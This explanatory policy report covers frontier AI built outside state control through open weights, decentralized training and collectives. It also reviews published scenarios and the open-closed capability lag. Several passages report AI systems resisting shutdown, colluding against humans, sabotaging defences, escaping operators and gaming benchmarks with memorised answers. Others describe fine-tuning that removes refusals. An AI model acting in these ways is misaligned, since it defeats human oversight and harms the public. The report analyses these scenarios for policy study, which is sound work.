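# Frontier AI developed outside states, through open weights, decentralized training and research collectives

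## What it would mean for frontier AI to have no state behind it

Frontier AI means the most generally capable AI models at a given time, and those close to them. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train these models in large datacenters, and many accounts of AI's future describe a race between the two governments. In a stateless future, no government would decide on the development of frontier AI, own it, pay for it or be able to stop it. Frontier capability might then come from models that anyone can download, from training runs spread over the internet, or from loose groups of researchers who build models in public.

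Frontier AI with no state behind it already exists in part. An OECD count in *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* found that more than half of the foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build products) on the market in 2025 were available for download. *Open-weight models*, an ongoing series of measurements by the research institute Epoch AI, put the best downloadable models about four months behind the best proprietary ones in May 2026. How far governments can control such models depends a good deal on how people make, copy and run them.

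### Making and running a model

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine these probabilities. The G7's digital ministers (2026) define weights as "the learned numerical parameters of an AI model produced through training".

Training begins with essentially random weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, documents the stages that follow in more detail than most developers publish. In pre-training, the team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code, mathematics and scientific literature. The model predicted each next token, and the training software compared the predictions with the real text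 and adjusted the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. It made about 450,000 adjustments, each after a batch of some 34 million tokens. Pre-training uses most of the computation and gives a model most of its knowledge. A shorter stage, mid-training, continued this process on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated text and raised the amount of text the model can process at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000.

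After these stages, a model can continue a text but is often poor at completing tasks. Reinforcement learning trains it to do so by trial and error. The model attempts tasks in a sandbox, with a search engine or in conversation with a simulated user. A verifier scores each outcome, and the software changes the weights to favour whatever succeeded. The K2-Horizon team used this method to produce five specialist versions, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It merged their weights into a single model in a few minutes, then trained that model on worked demonstrations.

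Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change the weights. Software loads them into the memory of AI chips, passes the user's text through the model, picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats. A company that offers a model to the public runs it in a datacenter and sends users only the output.

The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes and fit on a one-terabyte drive. One server of the type the team used to train the model, with eight Nvidia H200 chips and 141 gigabytes of memory on each, can load them all. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them needs no permission from the developer and no connection to its servers, and the developer cannot see what they do with the model. They can alter the model by training it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can teach the model Portuguese tax law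 or remove the refusals that the developer trained in, and it usually takes a small fraction of the original computation. The developer also cannot recall copies already in circulation. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, reports that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the weights are public.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

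A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's or a partner's service. Anthropic's Claude models are a current example. Users reach them only through an API, a channel for sending requests to machines that the user does not control (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*).

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its data and code are public. Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The headline repeats the company's claim that the model is open-source, but the licence is one reason to doubt it. A business that sells access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it passes a threshold of $20 million, and Lambert does not count licences with such conditions as open-source. The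 G7 ministers would classify such a model as "weights available", because they reserve "open weights" for models with an unrestricted licence. The broader definition of open-weight is more useful for questions about state control, because a licence binds only people whom a court can reach, and the weights work the same for everyone else.

An open-source model comes with its weights, its training code and enough information about its data for an outsider to study and rebuild the model. For K2-Horizon, a current example, the team released the final weights, 380 intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved earlier in training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code for each stage. The team did not package the data from the later stages in the same way, but it published the pipelines that regenerate that data. With enough chips, an outsider could repeat the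 training, or start from an intermediate checkpoint and train the model differently.

People disagree about how much data a developer must publish for a model to count as open source. PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI* reports that many developers want the training data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* treats equating training data with source code as a misunderstanding, and the G7 ministers accept a detailed description where law or technology rules out sharing the data. Few prominent releases meet even the weaker standard of describing the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none described its data as the Open Source Initiative asks. Someone who downloads such a model can use and modify it indefinitely but would have to work out on their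 own how to make the next one.

### Measuring the size of a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. A simple approximation gives most of it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four.

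Guidelines on the EU's AI Act that the European Commission (2025) issued give the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many of the largest models now have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a routing component sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. In most layers of the largest K2-Horizon model, the router picks 8 such blocks out of 192, alongside one that every token passes through. For these models N has to be the number of active parameters, the ones that take part in processing a given token. K2-Horizon has 379 billion parameters in total and about 23.6 billion active ones, and its pre-training and mid-training together came to about 17.0 trillion tokens:

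C ≈ 6 × (23.6 × 10⁹) × (17.0 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the total parameter count in the formula would make the answer sixteen times too large. The Commission also explains how to estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of its worked examples uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At those figures, a single Nvidia H100 chip would need about 154 years for this run, and two thousand would need four weeks.

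The sum is still an estimate. It leaves out reinforcement learning, where much of the computation goes into generating attempts, and the final round of demonstrations, which would add about 2%. It also leaves out the computation used to make synthetic data (text written by other models), which supplied about 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pre-training tokens. Under the Commission's rules, a developer must count the computation behind synthetic data it keeps private but may leave it out if the data is publicly accessible. Two identical models could therefore have different official totals if only one team published its data. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

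### Three routes, and how they combine

Open-weight release is the most familiar of the three routes to frontier AI with no state behind it. A developer trains a model itself and publishes the weights, and anyone who downloads them then has the capability. Decentralized training instead changes how the model is made, with machines that belong to several independent parties training it together over the ordinary internet. A single company can also spread a training run across several datacenters, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* distinguishes this practice, multi-site training, from pooling many people's spare hardware.

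*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case of pooling, Pluralis-8B. The startup Pluralis Research made the training run permissionless, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware could join. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters. Large runs have stayed in datacenters mainly because home connections are roughly a thousand times slower than the links inside a datacenter.

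In the remaining route, the research collective, volunteers or institutions build models together in public rather than inside a single commercial laboratory. Lambert lists BLOOM, the product of a large community-driven training run in 2022, among the important open models for research.

A project can take any of these routes without the others. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has open weights, but Meta trained it centrally on 16,384 H100 chips. In *A Third Path*, Long (2025) argues that open-source AI in general depends on rich corporations giving weights away. Long founded Pluralis to change this, but under its approach no participant ever obtains the full weights.

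The reasoning is economic. Long argues that volunteers alone will never supply enough computation for a frontier model, so contributors need a share of the income. That income would vanish if anyone could copy the model and serve it more cheaply elsewhere. Pluralis therefore cuts the model into consecutive stages and gives each contributor only one. Under the standard set in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), extracting a usable copy must take more computation than training the model from scratch. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) explore how to prevent any one participant from ever having access to the full set of weights. Training such a model would be decentralized, but its weights would not be open to download. The arrangement for Pluralis-8B was looser, since company-hosted services saved checkpoints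 during the run.

Developers can also publish models trained over decentralized networks. Nous Research, another startup in the field, trained its Hermes 4.3 model twice, once over its decentralized network Psyche and once centrally, and announced the release of both versions in *Introducing Hermes 4.3*. Collectives also vary, mainly in whose machines they use. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. It would be hard to make a model more open than that, but it clearly has a state behind it.

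### Four tests of statelessness

Calling a model "open" or "decentralized" therefore does not establish whether a government stands behind it. No standard definition of statelessness exists for AI, so this report uses a working definition based on four questions about a model.

| Test | What it asks | When a state is behind the model |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Who chooses to train the model, and to release it or hold it back? | A government directs the work or has to approve it |
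| Who owns the chips | Whose hardware does the training? | The run uses public supercomputers or a state-owned company's datacenter |
| Who pays | Where does the money for chips, power and staff come from? | Grants, subsidies or government contracts carry the cost |
| Who could stop it | Who is able in practice to halt the training, or to withdraw the model later? | A government can find the people or machines responsible and shut the work down |

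Answers will often be partial, as when a private company trains on its own chips with the help of a subsidy. The question about stopping concerns practical ability rather than legal authority, because nearly everyone who trains a model lives under some government that could outlaw it. The extreme case is a collectively trained model that no single party can halt, the "No-Off Problem" in the title of the 2024 paper on protocol learning.

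Llama 3.1 405B shows how the tests apply to an ordinary company model. Meta decided to train it and to publish the weights, which it released in July 2024. Meta owned the chips and paid for the training with money from its own business, mostly advertising, so no government made the decisions, owned the hardware or funded the work.

The US government could easily have stopped the training of Llama 3.1 405B if it had obtained the legal power to do so. The run lasted at least 54 days and used thousands of chips, at a company with a known address and executives who answer to American courts. Once Meta published the weights, neither the company nor Washington could withdraw the copies that people had downloaded. But producing a more capable model would require another large training run, and a government could stop Meta's next run as easily as it could have stopped this one. By these tests, Llama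 3.1 405B is a private model whose development was never stateless, even though no government can control the existing copies.

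## How published AI scenarios treat development outside states

AI scenarios are detailed stories about how the technology might develop. Governments use them to test plans, and forecasters write them to make vague expectations specific enough to check. Several published sets include a scenario in which governments lose control of the most capable models. It is usually one of five or eight in the set, and in most versions it ends badly.

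### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They drafted a set of scenarios and revised it after discussing it in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. The final scenarios differ in how many actors develop AGI and which countries gain power as a result.

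| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors develop AGI | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the top row, "decentralized development" means only that several actors build AGI at once. It does not refer to training over the internet, and the actors can be governments. Cold War 2 counts as decentralized even though the United States and China crowd out everyone else. AGI remains expensive, each country tries to deny the other chips and research, and they end up with roughly equal systems and a serious risk of war. In the coalition scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. The United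 States and its allies then restrict access to chips and data, and pull ahead. The Corked Bottle begins with an AI accident that leads to a treaty and international monitoring of datacenters. The United States and China sign the treaty but continue to fund powerful systems.

The Wild Frontier comes closest to a stateless future. Export controls fail, and new manufacturers make advanced chips widely available. Developers publish very powerful models, thieves steal the weights of other models, or AGI costs less to build than expected. Companies, criminals, political radicals and governments can then run their own systems, and little stops anyone from copying the best ones. Less cautious developers also train superintelligent systems. Some of these malfunction, and repeated disruptions strain governments' resources.

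By the four tests, this future is only partly stateless. Governments still build AGI, own chips and pay for training, alongside many others, but they can no longer stop anyone else from building it. The scenario depends on AGI being cheap and easy to develop, which the authors acknowledge is a strong assumption. They compare the result to cyberattacks, which many kinds of groups can carry out, and to American fears in the 1960s that dozens of countries might soon have nuclear weapons.

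Frontier AI can also escape state control without becoming decentralized. In The AGI Coup, a few well-resourced companies build AGI in a hurry, with inadequate safeguards. Their systems coordinate, gain influence over much of society and become too essential to switch off. Private companies make the decisions and governments lose power, but ordinary people and small research groups gain nothing.

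The columns track only American power and that of its adversaries, so they do not distinguish The Wild Frontier from a future in which smaller countries or research collectives gained at the expense of both. In the draft that the team showed its interviewees, the future led by nonstate actors was already a failure of governance, with a chaotic "neo-medieval" order. A more favourable possibility came up in the interviews, that open-source development could counterbalance the concentration of power in a few companies or states, but none of the eight scenarios has this as its main story.

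### Open models lead when progress slows

British officials have written two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030, and both give open models a larger role. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, developed the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* in 2023. Its staff chose five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would be and who would have access to it, and gave each two extreme outcomes. This produced 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and a group of experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

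In AI "Wild West", one of the five scenarios, many different actors own and run moderately capable systems, and tools designed for malicious use become more common. The owners include authoritarian states, so the scenario is not purely about development outside states. Unpredictable Advanced AI is closer to that subject. Developers release highly capable open-source models, and misuse and accidents then cause serious harm, although the benefits could be large if people manage to limit the damage. The summary does not identify the developers or the owners of the hardware, and nothing prevents others from copying the published models.

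The Government Office for Science replaced this set in June 2026 with *AI Scenarios 2030*. Its Open Frontier scenario is the most detailed of the recent scenarios in which open models do well. In it, progress slows after 2028 because conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Closed models still lead in cutting-edge research, but most businesses do not need them and turn to cheaper open-weight models. The leading companies lose much of their market value, which sets off a wider stock market fall. By 2030, American, European and Chinese firms compete at similar levels, and Chinese models are the default in most of the world outside the United States and Europe.

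The Open Frontier scenario does not specify who owns the chips. Nothing stops users from copying the models or removing their safeguards, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. Criminal groups and states run automated cyberattacks that last for weeks, and some AI systems escape their operators' control. The economy still grows, and medium-sized countries depend less on the United States. But the scenario is far from stateless, because companies with known addresses build the models, governments restrict the chip trade, and China gains influence from other countries' dependence on its technology.

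The office scored each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on several scales. On the distribution scale, a 5 means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that open and closed models are about equally capable.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | Have narrowed the gap |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | Have narrowed it significantly |
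| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | Have partly narrowed it |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | About 18 months behind |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | Further behind, after notable developers stop releasing them |

In these scenarios, open models come close to the frontier only where AI improves least. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold almost the whole market, and open models trail the frontier by 18 months, far more than the four months Epoch AI measured. In Take-Off, the leading American companies have merged into a partnership with their government, and China has nationalised its AI industry.

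*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), includes a scenario called Plateau, in which a shortage of training data limits progress, American investment stalls and Europe builds on open-source work. By 2027, attention has shifted to smaller, cheaper models that people run locally, adapted to particular languages and communities. AI becomes useful in narrow applications but never reaches general intelligence.

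A plausible reason for the pattern is that a developer some months behind catches up when the leader slows down. But these scenarios are weak evidence that open models could not lead if progress were rapid. The Government Office for Science chose its scenarios for contrast and did not estimate how likely each was. It does expect the frontier market to remain highly concentrated towards 2030.

### Open models in AI 2027

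*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known story of rapid AI progress, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain trains its models in its own datacenters and uses each one to speed up the research that produces the next. The first, Agent-0, takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, roughly 400 times the estimate for K2-Horizon in the previous section.

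In AI 2027, several public models, including one with open weights, match or surpass OpenBrain's Agent-0 in early 2026. OpenBrain responds by releasing the more capable Agent-1. After that, the company keeps its best systems for internal use, and the plot follows the two leading projects and their governments. By August 2027, American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power, including OpenBrain's 20%, and China has 10%. The remaining 20% is spread over the rest of the world, where no project plays a leading part before the story splits into its two endings.

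Secrecy and security fail to prevent the copying of OpenBrain's models. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence steals the weights of Agent-2 in less than two hours by taking about 4% of them from each of some 25 servers. The need for computing power is a more effective barrier. Six months later, DeepCent has the stolen model but still advances at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. Russian spies also obtain American research secrets, but these are of little use to a country without a large AI project.

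In the AI 2027 scenario, a private company called OpenBrain owns, pays for and makes the decisions about its models, but the American government could stop it and gradually takes more control. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) compares this to a government's relationship with a defence contractor. By October 2027, government officials sit on a committee that jointly manages the company. The committee must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, an AI that shows signs of working against its developers. The scenario has two endings, one in which they race on and AI wipes out humanity, and another in which they slow down and humans remain in control.

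Open models matter little in *AI 2027* because they lag too far behind the leading companies, as co-author Alexander (2025) explains in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Alexander puts the best open-source AI one or two years behind, which is about as long as AI in the story takes to go from speeding up research to superintelligence. When the leaders pass human level, open models are therefore only somewhat better than the best models of 2025 and cannot act as a check on the leaders. Alexander also expects governments to press companies such as Meta and DeepSeek to stop releasing weights once AI becomes good at hacking.

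The argument depends on how the open-closed lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, compares with the length of the takeoff. OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and, in the race ending, general superintelligence in December. If open models were only four months behind, a much shorter lag than Alexander assumed, they would reach the level of a superhuman AI researcher in December, when OpenBrain would already have superintelligence. Even this calculation is generous to open developers, because it assumes they can keep pace with systems that OpenBrain never releases.

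A slower takeoff would change the result. *AI 2027* considers it plausible that the advances it places in 2027 could take up to five times as long. If they took five years, a developer four months behind would remain a serious competitor throughout, provided it could still afford the training.

Some readers have objected that the story includes too little about how people misuse the open models of its day, for example to make engineered viruses. One answer is that these models are not yet good enough to do such work on their own, and that few groups want to do it. More capable models pose a greater danger in the story. When evaluators adapt Agent-3-mini to design biological weapons, they find it so effective that the government fears for civilisation if terrorists obtain the weights. OpenBrain offers the model to the public, but only through its own servers.

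The same team has since published its preferred scenario. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team recommends that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, with several companies in several countries developing AI slowly and safely. Superintelligence would then arrive in 2040. This scenario has more developers than the original, but governments would have more control over them because the plan relies on states to limit and inspect their work.

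### Buterin's reply and defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a reply to *AI 2027* in July 2025, which Kokotajlo (2025) reproduced with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. The reply mainly disputes the ending in which a misaligned AI destroys humanity, and most of its counterarguments concern defensive technology. Buterin argues that the scenario gives one group of AIs enormous new powers while barely improving everyone else's ability to protect themselves. He thinks a world with AI that can design such advanced weapons should also have much better medicine and more secure computers. He does not propose an alternative scenario with a different developer or different hardware.

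The idea behind this is defensive acceleration, often shortened to d/acc. Buterin set it out in "My techno-optimism", a 10,000-word essay responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen wanted faster technological progress in general, whereas Buterin would speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as better protection against airborne disease and software that is harder to hack. The "d" also stands for decentralized, because Buterin prefers defences that do not require everyone to trust a central authority.

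If the approach worked, it would make a stateless future less dangerous. Governments want to keep the weights of powerful models secret mainly because of what attackers could do with them. With strong defences already in place, releasing them publicly would do less damage, and defenders could use the model too.

Critics reply that, in *AI 2027*, AI systems would also design the defences. The most capable ones have formed an alliance, and they could withhold any defence that threatened their plans or deliver a poor version of it. Buterin's argument therefore needs several independent groups of leading AIs, and it is unclear how to bring that about. More developers might not be enough, since their systems could cooperate against humans. Pavel and colleagues cite early research suggesting that language models may be able to collude, although their AGI Coup scenario assumes collusion on a far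 greater scale than anyone has demonstrated.

The other scenarios do not settle whether wide access favours attackers or defenders, because each one assumes an answer from the start. In RAND's coalition scenario, widespread use of AGI gives society cheaper and more effective tools against cyberattacks. The Government Office for Science assumes nearly the opposite. Its Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have the same capability score, but defenders generally keep up in Slow Burn and fall behind in Open Frontier, where access is wider.

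### Why so few authors write such futures

Published scenarios do cover development outside states, but they seldom give it the long, dated narrative that *AI 2027* gives to a race. This may be partly because many authors write for national governments. Pavel and colleagues set out to help American policymakers, and the British office wrote for its own civil service. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on RAND exercises in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through an AI crisis.

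RAND and the British office both wrote for governments, and both imagined a world that governments cannot control. Writing for a government seems to have more influence on how authors judge that world. RAND measures outcomes by American power, so it treats dispersed development as a loss. The British office writes for a country that does not lead in AI, and it counts less dependence on the United States among the benefits of Open Frontier. A government audience also does little to explain *AI 2027*, which addressed a broad public and gave predictive accuracy as its goal.

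Race stories may also be easier to write, because they have identifiable actors who make decisions. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a study of superpowers and middle powers, partly supports this. It argues that futures with fast AI progress are easier to predict than most, because access to AI overwhelmingly determines who prevails. Formal models also tend to have a few clear players. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyses the race as a series of games and adds proliferation in a later extension, as a risk that might persuade the players to cooperate. A collective whose members come and go would be difficult to include as a player. Among RAND's vignettes, Cold War 2 has two named countries and a dispute over Taiwan, while The Wild Frontier has only "states", "corporations" and "nonstate actors". None of these works says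 that decentralized futures are left out because they are harder to write or model, so that explanation is conjecture.

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus suggests a commercial motive for such stories, describing them as practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which benefit when investors believe that AGI is near. That might help explain why the stories spread, but it is not evidence of why they were written. The companies would not obviously benefit from a plot in which the leading laboratory loses control of its own model.

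Scenario writers may also neglect this future because it is unlikely, given how few companies own most of the chips. The scenarios support the link between computing power and concentration. AGI stays with large companies and states in Cold War 2 because it remains expensive, and it spreads in The Wild Frontier because it becomes cheap. But low probability cannot explain RAND's selection, since its team deliberately looked for high-impact futures rather than the most probable ones. It better explains *AI 2027*, which tried to predict what would happen. Even there, Alexander attributes the minor role of open models primarily to the speed of the takeoff.

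Although published AI scenarios emphasize races, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China has received comparatively little rigorous attention.

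## How open-weight releases spread frontier capability

Of the three routes, only open-weight release has put models close to the frontier into public hands. Estimates of how far these models trailed the best closed ones in 2026 range from about four to ten months, depending on what researchers tested and how they measured the gap. A few companies make the leading open models, and the strongest come from China.

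### From the developer's datacenter to other people's machines

Open-weight releases start with an ordinary company that trains a model in datacenters it owns or rents. The leading open developers seem to use much less computation than the leading closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It estimates that OpenAI used eleven times as much for GPT-5, which came out almost six months earlier, but labels that figure speculative. The two models score within two points of each other on Epoch's index of general capability. If the GPT-5 estimate is roughly right, developers can match a frontier model months later with far less computation than was used to train it.

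The developer then uploads the weights to a public website, usually Hugging Face. Moonshot published its current flagship there in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

Many people use open models without downloading them. Hosting companies load the weights onto their own chips and sell access, much as closed developers do. One hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. That is twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, had open weights. OpenRouter's traffic is not representative of all AI use because it excludes people who use ChatGPT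 or Claude directly.

People who hold the weights can also change them, for example by fine-tuning away a model's refusals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this as often easy. Compression reduces the resources needed to run a model. The most common method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed for the weights by three quarters, usually with some loss of accuracy. Distillation transfers capability into a different model.

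### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can be smaller than the teacher and have a different design, because it never receives the teacher's weights.

A developer with full access to the teacher model can train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the correct token alone because they also show which other tokens the teacher rated nearly as highly. Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, but they can still collect its answers to a large number of prompts and train the student to predict those answers as it would any other text.

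Developers routinely distil open models, although licences can complicate this. Meta's licence for its latest open model also covers the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether other developers can legally train on them, according to Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026).

Distilling closed models is more contentious, because their developers' terms forbid customers from using the outputs to build competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek had faced a similar accusation in 2025 over its R1 model. It replied that it had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that its training data came from the web and so would include some text from other AI systems.

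Even if every accusation is true, the number of exchanges is not a measure of how much of a model's ability came from them. Cloutier and colleagues argue that rivals catch up by working out what a leading laboratory did and reproducing it, and that distillation speeds this up. The Decoder suggests distillation may also explain a weakness in Kimi K3, which trailed American models by a wide margin when the US government tested its ability to exploit software flaws. If closed models refuse most requests for working attacks, a model trained on their answers would have few examples to learn from. But Moonshot may just have put less effort into training that skill.

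How long open models will keep lagging behind closed ones depends partly on how much their developers rely on distillation. Closed companies could slow developers who rely on it heavily by policing accounts and hiding their models' reasoning, but these measures would achieve little if open developers mostly reproduce the methods independently. Outsiders would need to see the training data to know how much open developers rely on distillation, and few developers of prominent open models describe that data in full.

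### Measuring the open-closed lag

Epoch AI measures the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day in a period, its researchers take the best open-weight model available and find the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model. The time since that date is the day's lag, and they average these lags over the period.

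For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. By these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was between five and eight months behind at release. But the scores have margins of error, so Epoch recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up if the model beats the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. Kimi K2.6 may well count as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under this rule, which would shorten its lag.

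Another method compares models one benchmark at a time. Researchers set a series of threshold scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measure the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. A 2026 comparison applied this method to 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones, and obtained about 110 measurements of the lag.

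Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For closed models, this length has been doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

AISI tested only hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and matched the open models with earlier closed models that had similar success rates. It also tested models on longer attacks against simulated networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry instead used a version of the ECI that covers only cybersecurity.

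| Source | Period or date | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General capability | 3 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
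| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the variation comes from how researchers measure the gap, even when they use the same data. Epoch AI's figure of four months would rise to six if an open model had to score strictly higher than a closed model to count as catching up. Epoch AI also reports an average gap of 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). By Epoch AI's estimate, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points corresponds to nearly seven months of progress.

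The difference between public and private benchmarks probably reflects how developers train their models. They can train on material that closely resembles public questions, and sometimes the questions themselves end up in the training data. Epoch thinks it plausible that open developers optimise for public benchmarks more than closed ones do, and warns that its estimate may therefore be too low. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a related problem. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Code that the model reproduced from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memorisation does not by itself explain why open models do worse on private tests.

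Private benchmarks may also exaggerate the lag. Researchers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host that sets up a model badly will lower its score. I would still give the private results more weight, since users mostly bring problems that developers haven't tuned their models for.

Cloutier and colleagues prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on the benchmarks they selected.

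The lag also varies by skill. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 entered a ranking of website-building ability in first place. On professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, meaning graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. In hacking, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long attacks, though it considers the second result weaker because it tested fewer networks.

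In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen, and no open model had matched them when the institute made its estimate. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the model can build complete working attacks on its own, an ability that Anthropic had announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but tests by others support the finding.

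Researchers disagree about whether open models' lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models match the first closed model of each era in about half the time they took in the previous era. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. This pattern rests on three cases and depends on which model is chosen to start each era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it, about 70% of the time they took to match o1-preview.

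AISI also found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen for most of 2025. But in the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag in general capability was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch's estimate rose from three months to four, which is weak evidence of whether the lag is growing or shrinking, because the earlier figure is an average over almost three years and the later one over only five months.

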